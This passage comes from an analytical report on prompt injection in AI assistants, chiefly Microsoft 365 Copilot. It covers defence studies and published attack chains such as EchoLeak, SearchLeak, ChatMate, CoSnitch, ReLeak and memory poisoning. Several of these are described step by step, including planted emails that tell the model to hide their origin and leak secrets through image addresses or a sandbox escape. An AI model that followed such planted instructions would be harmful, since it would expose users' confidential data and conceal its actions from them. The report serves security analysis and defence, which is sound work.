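The researchers gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and sometimes information that an outsider would lack, such as a detector's confidence score, so these percentages do not mean that 96% of hostile tickets would succeed against a real help desk. They tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They also think detectors are worth having, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the contest suggests that a vendor might face worse attacks than the automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios,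 automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Deep and colleagues tested defences against a persistent attacker. They work mainly for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and their recommendations include its product. They hid three secrets in the vendor's instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and had another copy of the model try to extract them by direct injection. The attacker sent ten messages a round and learned from the replies. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. Screening of the user's messages failed at round 39, a list of security rules at round 49 and markers around the user's text at round 84. A written statement of the hierarchy lasted until round 247, and rules at both the start and the end of the instructions lasted until round 277. The hierarchy in this test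 was only stated in words, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained to follow one.

The failures usually came suddenly, after a long period in which almost nothing leaked. A two-day test could easily end during that period. A longer review would be more likely to reveal the weakness but would not remove it.

One defence, an ordinary program that blocked any reply containing text from the vendor's instructions, did hold throughout. Its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring program also looked for exact matches. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would have missed a reply containing an encoded secret. Even so, this defence did not depend on the model's judgement, which is why many people who blame the models put their hopes in the software around them.

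### How resistant the newest models are

Models have become harder to mislead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. Two related models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures for October's GPT-6 Sol, which failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. If the tests were comparable, Sol's failure rate on indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months.

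OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, which it documented in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Given such progress, results on 2025 models may not hold for later ones.

The gap between the two kinds of attack has stayed wide. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on indirect attacks about 75 times as often as on direct ones, and the ratio for GPT-6 Sol is even larger. Some of this gap may reflect how hard the particular tests were, but there is also a technical reason to expect it, since the model has to read a ticket's contents to do its job. For an assistant inside an older product, the indirect figure usually matters more because most hostile text arrives in emails, tickets and documents.

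These percentages don't measure the chance that a real product will leak data. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's results, which count successful attempts in the company's own test environments. A product might resist attacks better than its model did in tests if it has further safeguards, or worse if attackers adapt as Nasr's team did.

Vendors of help desk software usually buy their models from companies such as OpenAI. A vendor that delayed its release from August to October would have gained a little by launching with a better model, but one that released in August could have switched to that model in October. In both cases, the assistant would still have followed some hidden instructions.

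### Why 1% may be too high

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, and for many purposes it is. An attacker can try again, though, as with the filter that catches 95% of attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success by the 24th attempt and about a 95% chance by the 100th. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%, a vendor would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000. GPT-6 Sol has roughly reached that level against direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but is far from it against indirect ones.

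Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and it can overstate or understate the risk from repeated attacks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that some scenarios resist repeated attacks much better than the formula implies. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, however, the attacker learned from its failures, so its later attempts were more likely to succeed than its early ones.

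The expected number of successful attacks doesn't depend on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies use the help desk and each receives one hostile ticket. At an average failure rate of 1%, we should expect about 100 of those tickets to mislead the assistant. Attackers can also make many attempts with little effort. When Microsoft invited the public to attack a set of defences, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts.

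Engineers would not accept this failure rate in a database. They would consider a parameterised query broken if it let one in every hundred malicious inputs run as a command.

### Whether an incurable flaw excuses the vendor

One objection is that vendors who know a model will sometimes follow strangers' instructions can decide not to connect it to customer records, or not to let it send anything out. On this view, the model's weakness lets an attack through, but the attack does harm only because of the vendor's decision. David C's advice about products that cannot tolerate the remaining risk supports this objection.

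By this reasoning, the more firmly a company believes that the flaw is permanent, the less excuse it has for releasing a vulnerable product. OpenAI knew about prompt injection long before it launched Atlas and had been building defences against it, yet it still released an agent that can act in a user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI now advises people to keep the agent logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their email and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it give up much of what makes the agent attractive. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes Willison, who goes further. He expects that the whole idea of an agent working through a browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

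A defender of the vendors could answer that businesses already rely on people who can be fooled. Fraudsters trick support workers too, and companies respond by training the workers and limiting their authority rather than closing the help desk. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams for this reason. If an assistant is no easier to fool than the worker who uses it, and saves that worker an hour a day, even a careful vendor with no competitors might release it.

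The comparison has some force, but an assistant exposes a company in ways that a gullible employee does not. Wording that fools one copy of a model will often fool the copies other customers use. A worker who sees the same odd ticket five times may become suspicious, while the assistant may read each one afresh. The vendor also chooses the assistant's level of access and can set it lower than the worker's.

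The objection therefore succeeds against the broadest form of the view. The models' weakness can explain why a slower vendor would also have shipped an assistant that strangers can mislead, but not why the assistant had access to so much data or why the product would load a picture from any address on the internet. Blaming haste for those choices, though, requires showing that more time would have changed them. A vendor might conduct a long, thorough review and still give its assistant wide access, accepting a known risk because customers will pay for that access.

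### What should happen if the models are to blame

If the models are the main cause, careful vendors should suffer these attacks as well as careless ones. Companies that make their own models are a good test, because they understand the weakness better than their customers do and can retrain a model when it fails. OpenAI's Atlas fits the prediction. The company had prepared its defences well before launch, but its automated attacker later found a new class of injection, and OpenAI had to issue an update with a retrained model. Its own researchers found the problem first, so the episode is evidence both that the flaw persists and that OpenAI took care to address it.

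If the models are at fault, flaws should also return after vendors fix them, when attackers reword their instructions or place them in content that nobody had thought to test. A repeat is stronger evidence for this view when the attacker has found a new way to mislead the model, which even a patient vendor might have missed, than when the data leaves by a route with a well-known remedy. Finally, prompt injections should succeed less often as models improve, even at vendors that release features as fast as before.

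## The case that vendors are managing the risk

A vendor that cannot stop a model from following instructions planted by outsiders, known as prompt injection, may still be able to protect its customers' data if the software around the model has strong enough safeguards. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft said it expects some injections to succeed and designs its products so that those injections do not harm customers. A help-desk vendor could likewise accept that hidden text will sometimes mislead its assistant, as long as several other safeguards would also have to fail before account details leaked.

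### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft's instructions to the model include a warning not to obey outside text. This first layer of defence is probabilistic, and weak by itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that such a warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Researchers at Microsoft proposed Spotlighting, which became the second layer and is also probabilistic. Its simplest mode, delimiting, marks only where the outside text begins and ends. Datamarking replaces the spaces in that text with a marker, so "please refund my order" becomes "please^refund^my^order". Encoding converts the text to a standard code that a capable model can still read, such as base64, in which "refund" becomes "cmVmdW5k".

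Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each of which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. The researchers advise against relying on delimiting, because an attacker who learned the vendor's instructions could imitate the markers. They recommend encoding only for the most capable models, since weaker ones make mistakes decoding the text.

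But a demand for one keyword is a crude injection, and Nasr and colleagues got past Spotlighting more than 95% of the time with attacks adapted to it. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, and they expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. Hines and colleagues had described the marking as a signal of where the text came from. If Google's explanation is right, Spotlighting works more by garbling attacks than by showing the model which text to trust, and an attacker needs only wording that survives the garbling.

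The third layer, Prompt Shields, is also probabilistic. It is a classifier designed to detect injections before they influence the answer. Microsoft trained it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. If it flags a ticket, the application must block the ticket or respond in some other way.

The remaining layers don't depend on recognising an attack. Administrators can attach sensitivity labels to files and set rules that stop Copilot from summarising the labelled ones. Microsoft counts such access controls as deterministic, since a model can't leak a file it never receives. But these rules protect only labelled files, and many customers have neglected labelling for years.

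Microsoft also blocks known leak routes deterministically, as it did after Rehberger's report about pictures, and says it looks for variants of each flaw instead of closing a single path. These blocks help, but flaws in their design can still let data out. *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) reports that the SearchLeak attack on Copilot sent data out through Bing, which was on the list of approved sites.

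When a harmful action is still possible, Microsoft relies on the user's consent, a safeguard that is partly probabilistic and partly deterministic. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

### A public test of the layers

Microsoft invited the public to attack several of these defences at once. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 attempts over two phases. (Microsoft's figure of 370,000 prompts covers only the first phase.) Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. To win, an email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the model send a message to a particular address. In the version closest to data theft, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

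The organisers told participants how each defence worked and which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but withheld the vendor's instructions and the exact name of the sending tool. Besides Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, the organisers tested TaskTracker, which looks for signs inside the model that outside text has changed its task, and an "LLM judge", a second model that checks each email for injections.

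The table gives results from the first phase. The success rates are for the data-theft version with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the numbers of attempts are averages across all versions of the task.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a successful team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
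| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All four together | 17% | not reported |

Layering defenses clearly helped, partly because disguising an attack tended to weaken it. About 19% of the emails that the detectors caught had made the model call the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. An attacker who has to both evade a detector and manipulate the model therefore has a harder job than one who has to do only one of these.

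Fewer than 1% of first-phase attempts succeeded from start to finish, but one in six of the teams that tried the fully defended data-theft version solved it. A vendor worried about casual pranksters can take comfort from the first figure, but the second is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, especially one who can automate a few hundred attempts.

Microsoft's own commercial detector, Prompt Shields, was the weakest of the defences. It struggled because honest emails are also full of instructions, which is a problem for any product that handles office mail. One successful attack read like a note from a stressed colleague, who asked for a confirmation to be sent and offered pizza and beer in return. The LLM judge was much better at spotting such messages but cost much more to run.

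For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, strengthened the instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o mini. This is the best experimental evidence for the vendors' case, because the defenders learned from attacks and regained the advantage. But the second phase was shorter and drew fewer people, and the organisers changed so much at once that they cannot tell which change mattered.

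The result also depended on the defenses around the model. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks against GPT-5 in its high-reasoning mode without the detectors, 22.8% still worked. They also had a model write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had succeeded in the contest, and ten worked against GPT-5.2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are both older than the GPT-6 models.

### What counts as a vulnerability

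A vendor that expects some injections to succeed needs a rule for deciding which ones to fix. Microsoft uses its "AI bug bar", a severity scale for flaws in AI products. Microsoft (2023) said the scale was meant to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing reports.

Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft assigns no severity to an injection that only influences the model's output, and it doesn't count extracting the vendor's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

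In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell publicly challenged how Microsoft applied this standard. TecnetOne, a technology company that reviewed the dispute, says he had reported four issues in Copilot. Two were direct and indirect prompt injection, each of which could expose Copilot's hidden instructions. He could also get a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as plain text, and he could run commands inside the isolated Linux system that Copilot uses. Microsoft declined to call any of these vulnerabilities. It said the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data or extra privileges.

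Russell replied that Microsoft could not blame a limitation common to all models, because Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. He blamed inadequate input checking. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, takes a position between Microsoft's and Russell's on the exposure of hidden instructions. It does not regard exposure as a vulnerability in itself, but sees a real risk if the instructions contain secrets or if the product relies on them to enforce security rules.

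Russell's comparison is good evidence that Copilot could have refused. But it doesn't rebut Microsoft's point about consequences, because a user who gets a prohibited file into his own session has not harmed anyone else. Based on the facts TecnetOne gives, Microsoft applied its published rule consistently.

Small faults can add up, so a vendor that follows this rule and judges each report by the harm it could do alone may leave parts of a later attack in place. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, each of which defeated a different guardrail. The bug bar also affects the public record, because Microsoft's count of vulnerabilities omits behaviour that it does not class as a vulnerability.

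### Finding and repairing flaws

Vendors offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for security flaws that the vendors' own reviewers missed. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Valid reports of AI flaws rose by 210%, findings of prompt injection by 540%, and the number of programmes that accept AI reports by 270%. If the figures cover the same programmes, injection findings per programme rose by about 70%, while valid AI reports per programme fell slightly. The rise in reports might mean that products became less secure or that more people looked for flaws, so it is good evidence only that outsiders are looking.

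The rewards a vendor offers influence which flaws researchers look for. Microsoft pays people who report flaws in Copilot, but not normally for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It also tends not to pay for types of flaw if it is already investigating a broad mitigation for them. That avoids paying repeatedly for the same discovery, but it gives researchers little reason to check whether a known weakness remains elsewhere in the product.

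Reporting a flaw can also be difficult. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. The security company Tenable first contacted GitHub about an injection in Copilot Chat on July 9, 2025. GitHub insisted on a reporting portal that Tenable could not use, and four weeks passed before Microsoft, GitHub's owner, opened a case. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor decided that the problem was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should deal with it.

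Vendors and security researchers sometimes cooperate much better. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post about attacks that spread through Word documents, thanks Microsoft's teams for working with its author on the fixes, though the two sides extended the disclosure period from 90 to 144 days.

When customers install software themselves, an attacker can study a patch and target those who haven't applied it yet. When an assistant runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can protect every customer at once as soon as it has a fix. For example, Microsoft (2026) says it has already fully mitigated CVE-2026-42895, a Copilot flaw from June 2026, and that customers don't need to do anything. In its advisory, Microsoft credits an outside researcher, rates the flaw Critical on its own scale and 6.5 on CVSS, and reports no exploitation.

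Microsoft says it published that advisory for transparency. Without it, users would have had little chance of learning about the flaw. They still have to trust the vendor, because they cannot compare the repaired version with the old one and the advisory does not include how long the flaw was open.

### How much of the work falls to customers

Microsoft has kept adding protections since its 2025 account. Microsoft Defender, its security product, can now stop agents that customers build in Copilot Studio when it detects a suspicious action. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced a filter that looks for injections in incoming email and quarantines the most obvious ones. The filter is on by default, but only for customers on higher-priced plans, so a small firm on a cheaper plan may use the same assistant without it.

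Other protections require a lot of setup. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance team that builds an agent to answer questions about invoices and connects it to an outside company's tool for checking bank details. The agent relies on the tool's description to know when and how to use it. After the team approves the tool, someone adds a hidden instruction to the description to attach the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent gives a sensible answer but also sends the invoices to the attacker.

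Microsoft recommends approving only known suppliers of tools, running Prompt Shields on tool descriptions, blocking sensitive data in tool calls and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent may do on its own as well as what it may access. These are sensible measures, and several would work even if the model had been completely fooled. But the customer has to choose and configure them, and Microsoft concedes that the default settings may not trigger any alert.

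In the example, the finance team approves the outside tool without a separate security review. Microsoft says the attack exploits trust in that tool rather than a vulnerability in Copilot. This is accurate, but it means a vendor can manage its own part of the risk well and still leave a large part to customers who may know much less about it.

### Whether assistants will harden with use

Microsoft likens its approach to the way software companies dealt with memory errors such as buffer overflows. Programmers kept making those errors, so engineers added protections that assumed the errors would continue. A program with a stack canary keeps a secret value next to important data and stops if an overflow has changed it. Address space layout randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know where they are. Data execution prevention stops the processor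 from running code in memory reserved for data. The errors remained, but attackers often had to combine several where one had been enough.

By this comparison, it is reasonable to release a product with a weakness that can't be fixed, provided that each year's attacks make the next year's harder to carry out. Some of the comparison fits language models well. Spotlighting's random markers resemble the canary's secret value, and SearchLeak needed three steps, which suggests that Microsoft's guardrails had at least made theft more complicated.

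Data execution prevention does not transfer well to language models, because it enforces a separation between instructions and data that they lack. An attacker's wrong guess about memory often crashes the program, which may alert somebody, whereas an assistant that ignores an injection continues with its task, such as summarising a ticket. Hardening software while people are using it can also hurt those users, as it did during the decade of breaches before SQL injection declined.

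If vendors are managing the risk, researchers should find most flaws before criminals do, and vendors should fix them quickly. ReLeak, a set of three Copilot flaws that became public in December 2026, fits this pattern so far. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that their discoverers at Cato AI Labs know of no affected customers. But the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and it thinks "too little progress has been made".

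If vendors are managing the risk, flaws should also become rarer or harder to exploit. Microsoft says that some attacks researchers reported on Copilot no longer work. The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of progress, because it rises when vendors pay more people to look and falls when they define vulnerabilities more narrowly. A better measure is the effort an attack takes, such as the number of attempts skilled people need against each new version of a product. If that number keeps rising, the vendors' confidence is justified even if new flaws keep appearing. But quick repairs will not be enough to show that vendors are managing the risk if attackers can keep reusing a leak route that the vendor has already closed elsewhere in the product.

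## Assistants in office software: would a review have caught the flaws?

An assistant in an office suite reads its user's email, so any stranger who knows an employee's address can put text in front of it. Researchers have found one way after another to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot since January 2025, which makes it the best-documented assistant of this kind. Three questions help to judge whether a better security review would have prevented a given flaw:

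- Was the technique public before the vendor released the feature? If so, a reviewer had reason to look for it.
- Would a control that engineers already knew about have stopped the attack?
- Did the vendor repair ordinary code or change the model? Engineers can correct ordinary code before release as well as after it, whereas a weakness in the model might have survived any review.

If the attack technique was already public, a control against it was known, and the flaw could be fixed in ordinary code, this suggests that the review failed, whether from haste or for some other reason. A new technique that only retraining could address would suggest that the flaw was in the model.

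Hindsight makes flaws look easier to spot than they were. Vendors also rarely publish the flaws their reviewers caught in time, so the known cases can show what reviews miss but not how often reviews fail.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending a single email, and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack stage by stage.

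1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such messages, but this one read like an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Retrieval put the attacker's email into the context alongside the company's own documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive details, wrote them into a web address and included the address in its answer. The email also told it to keep quiet about the email, so the employee could not see where the address came from.
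4. The employee's browser requested the address as though it were a picture, which delivered the details to the attacker.

Two barriers should have stopped the last stage. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. Copilot's pages also had a content security policy, a list of approved sites from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore requested the picture through Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server.

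Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* adds that customers were vulnerable under Microsoft's default settings. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, before EchoLeak became public on June 11, 2025.

Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both judged that an outsider could exploit it easily, without any action by the victim. They differed mainly on scope, the CVSS term for whether the damage reaches beyond the faulty component, which here depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it reads are one system or two. Microsoft decided that the damage did reach further, and also counted a small risk of altered data.

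Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses in November 2023. By then, Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft had fixed a flaw in Bing Chat that leaked data through images. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral describe such attacks as largely theoretical before EchoLeak because nobody had confirmed a real breach. The lack of a confirmed breach might explain why a manager gave the risk a low priority, but not why a reviewer would be unaware of it.

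Reddy and Gujral match each stage to entries in existing security standards, such as the principle of least privilege. Categories this broad fit almost any flaw, so most of the matches prove little. The match for the Teams service, server-side request forgery, is more persuasive. In this attack, an outsider gets a company's server to fetch an address of the outsider's choosing. OWASP had listed it among the ten leading risks to web applications in 2021. A reviewer who asked which of the approved sites would fetch outside addresses had a good chance of finding the Teams service.

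Reddy and Gujral also think strictly separating outside text from trusted text could have blocked the attack. But their example of this separation uses tags around the outside text and an instruction to the model, much like the marking that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

The repairs Reddy and Gujral mention were to the software around the model. Copilot began removing embedded pictures and the previously overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Customers also reportedly gained a way to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, EchoLeak exploited design flaws typical of assistants that use retrieval. To catch those flaws, a longer review would have had to question a design that much of the industry shared, but it could have blocked the route by which data leaked without doing so.

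### Three attacks from the summer of 2026

Varonis, a data security company, published the SearchLeak attack on June 15, 2026. The victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained an instruction for Copilot's business search page. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and files, and the results leaked through an image that Bing fetched.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a timing error that let this happen. Copilot made dangerous formatting harmless only after it had finished its answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the picture before the safeguard acted. This mistake is not specific to language models, and The Next Web points out that security teams have dealt with both it and server-side request forgery for years.

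Varonis had used the same kind of link before in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. It reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique still worked in the business product, which was supposed to have extra guardrails. This is among the hardest of the Copilot cases to excuse, because Microsoft already had a working example of the attack and could have tried it on the business product.

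The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives SearchLeak's severity scores as 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database. The one-point gap matches how much a score drops when an attack requires the user to click. For EchoLeak, Microsoft gave the higher score.

ChatMate, an attack that researchers at the data security company Rubrik published in August, started with a malicious document and let the attacker converse live with the victim's Copilot, reading each answer before choosing the next prompt. Lahav (2026) acknowledges in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that Reprompt already allowed a similar exchange, but ChatMate established it in a new way.

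When Copilot needs to analyse a spreadsheet or produce a file, it writes small programs and runs them in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the network and other systems. A safety layer refused programs only if they looked suspicious, so the researchers disguised theirs as something harmless. They then used weaknesses in the sandbox to break out. The flaw's severity score was 8.8 out of 10.

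Microsoft had chosen the right control, isolation, before anyone attacked. Lahav remarks that a sandbox for an attacker's code is very hard to build properly. ChatMate is weaker evidence of neglect than SearchLeak, because even an experienced team with plenty of time can get isolation wrong.

Varonis followed with CoSnitch later in August. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of flaws that combined malicious links with poisoned memory. Copilot can store facts about its user for later conversations. If an attacker adds an instruction to that memory, it keeps working after the original conversation ends, even if the user deletes the malicious link or email.

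Johann Rehberger had warned Microsoft about poisoned memory in Copilot the previous autumn. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he planted an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein. After the user asked for a summary and answered a harmless follow-up question, Copilot silently saved the instruction to memory and then leaked passwords the user typed in later conversations. Rehberger had published a similar attack on ChatGPT's memory in September 2024, before Microsoft added memory to Copilot.

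Microsoft reported those memory flaws as fixed in December 2025. Rehberger thinks Microsoft probably trained the model further and filtered incoming text more. Both defences are probabilistic, so a new way of poisoning the memory would not be surprising. Microsoft had also made choices about memory that did not depend on the model. It turned the function on by default, and as late as April 2026 its documentation said that changes to memory left no entry in the audit log. An administrator who suspected an attack would have had no record of when the instruction arrived.

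### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak now works for Cato Networks, a network security company that bought Aim Security in September 2025. On December 3, 2026, the team followed up with *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three zero-click attack chains for extracting data through Copilot. All three began as EchoLeak had, with hidden instructions in an email that Copilot retrieved and followed, but they differed in how the data got out. Faisal reports that Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of them.

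Copilot put confidential details into the address of a picture in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loaded the picture through Bing, which Copilot's pages trusted, and Bing's servers passed the request on to the attacker. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the earlier SearchLeak attack used a similar channel but required a click.

Copilot can save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files to a company's online storage. The hidden instructions made it save a file containing a link with confidential details in the address. Microsoft's servers, which process new files in the background, followed the link. This sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A safeguard that examined only Copilot's on-screen answers would have missed this.

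The researchers got Copilot's code interpreter to run a program that sent confidential details straight to an outside server. The program ran in a sandbox, and Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. Microsoft scored this flaw 7.4, then raised the score to 8.6. Customers can also add the interpreter to agents they build, but nobody has confirmed that those agents were vulnerable.

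A security review might have caught each of these flaws at a different point. For the interpreter, Microsoft already had a deterministic defence in theory, and a reviewer needed to test whether it worked. Rubrik's researchers also escaped from Copilot's sandbox that summer, and their account appeared in the same weeks that Cato was submitting its reports. That two teams escaped the same sandbox at about the same time suggests that the tests before release were not rigorous enough.

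For the generated files, a reviewer would have had to follow Copilot's output into the storage system and ask what other software would do with it. This is harder because the people who built the background processing probably never expected a stranger to influence the contents of an employee's own files. But the problem was possible to think of, since Aim Labs had looked in January 2025 at getting SharePoint's servers to fetch outside addresses, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline of EchoLeak.

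The Cato researchers also directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. A vendor can run the same kind of search on its own product before release, even if the use of agents could suggest that Copilot had become harder to break by hand. The cost is small compared with the revenue from an office suite, and OpenAI already attacks its browser agent with a trained model.

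Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Depending on when Cato reported each flaw, Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to repair the interpreter, on September 17; 83 to 105 days to repair the generated files, on November 11; and 87 to 109 days to repair the Bing route, on November 15. The route Microsoft had most reason to know about was therefore open the longest. Other products presumably depend on Bing's picture service, which could have made it awkward to change, but Microsoft had also had since June to think about SearchLeak.

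### A picture leak that keeps returning

Researchers realised that data could be stolen through a picture's address soon after ChatGPT gained the ability to read web pages. On April 9, 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious page could make ChatGPT summarise the user's conversation and send the summary out this way. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had noticed the problem a few days earlier. Rehberger writes in *ChatGPT Plugins* that, after some discussion, OpenAI replied that displaying such pictures was a feature and that it planned no changes.

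OpenAI's answer shows that someone at the company had heard about the risk, understood it well enough to discuss it, and decided to keep the function. This suggests that the cause was neither haste nor a flaw in the model that couldn't be fixed. More time for review would have made a difference only if it had changed that decision. OpenAI later added protections.

Microsoft responded better. According to Embrace The Red, it was the first vendor to acknowledge and fix the leak, which Rehberger reported in Bing Chat in 2023. Anthropic, Google and others followed. Vendors usually responded by allowing only approved sites, and attackers soon turned to those sites. In September 2023 Google let its assistant Bard read users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Bard blocked pictures from unknown sites, but Rehberger got data out through a Google scripting service that it allowed. Google fixed this within about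 a month, and Rehberger published the attack that November, 14 months before Aim Labs used a Teams service in much the same way.

Rehberger found a different opening in autumn 2025. Copilot could now write a small web page and display it inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary pictures from the page, evidently because someone at Microsoft remembered the old leak, but it let through requests for other outside content, such as background images and fonts. Rehberger reported the problem on October 16, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it on November 12, paid him a bounty in December and finished the repair on March 5, 2026, 140 days after his report.

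The preview is the most revealing case in the series because someone seems to have reviewed it. The reviewer blocked pictures, the known example of the leak, but did not fix the general problem that text from the model could cause a request to an outside server. More weeks of testing pictures would not have helped, because the reviewer needed to check what else on a web page makes the browser fetch something.

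Rehberger also found that the approved lists differed between Copilot in Word, in Excel and elsewhere, and that they included sites for testing unfinished software. Some entries seemed to contain individual employees' usernames. He concluded that such lists were not a reliable barrier for Copilot. Checking such a list is routine work that requires no understanding of language models.

The leak returned partly because Copilot gained new functions. Cato argues that each added ability, such as displaying images, writing files or running code, became a new way for data to leave. This fits the preview, the generated files and the interpreter. It doesn't excuse the review process, though, because one of the main purposes of threat modelling is to work out whether a new function reopens a known route.

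The Bing route is harder to attribute to new functions. Varonis published it on June 15, 2026 as part of a chain that Microsoft had already fixed. Cato reported a zero-click version no more than ten weeks later. Microsoft may have closed only the entry point that SearchLeak used, or it may have blocked one path through Bing and left a neighbouring one open. Either way, it fixed the reported attack without fully closing the Bing route, although it says it looks for variants of each flaw.

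A stronger control was available. Google and OpenAI let their assistants load or visit an address on their own only if their search engines already list it as a public page. An address containing an employee's password will not be in any search index, because nobody has ever published it. An attacker can still extract small amounts of data by choosing among real pages, but cannot steal data in bulk this way. When Rehberger wrote about this control in 2026, he did not think Copilot had anything similar.

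### Confidential emails and a fault in the code

In early 2026, Copilot mishandled confidential emails without any attacker being involved. From around January 21, its chat summarised emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they were labelled confidential and the company had set a rule to block Copilot from processing them. Microsoft traced this to a code error and began releasing a fix in early February.

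The error gave users summaries of messages they had written themselves, so, as Microsoft pointed out, it did not show anyone an email they had no right to open. The rule still failed at its purpose, because companies set it to keep certain text away from the model altogether, for instance to keep a promise to a client or meet a legal duty.

The model worked normally, summarising the emails the program gave it, but the program gave it the wrong ones. Access controls are supposed to hold even when an injection succeeds, but like any deterministic defence, they work only if the code implementing them is correct. A routine test would have exposed this fault with little effort. An engineer puts a labelled email in every folder, asks Copilot about each one, and repeats this automatically whenever the code changes.

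### Slack and Google Workspace

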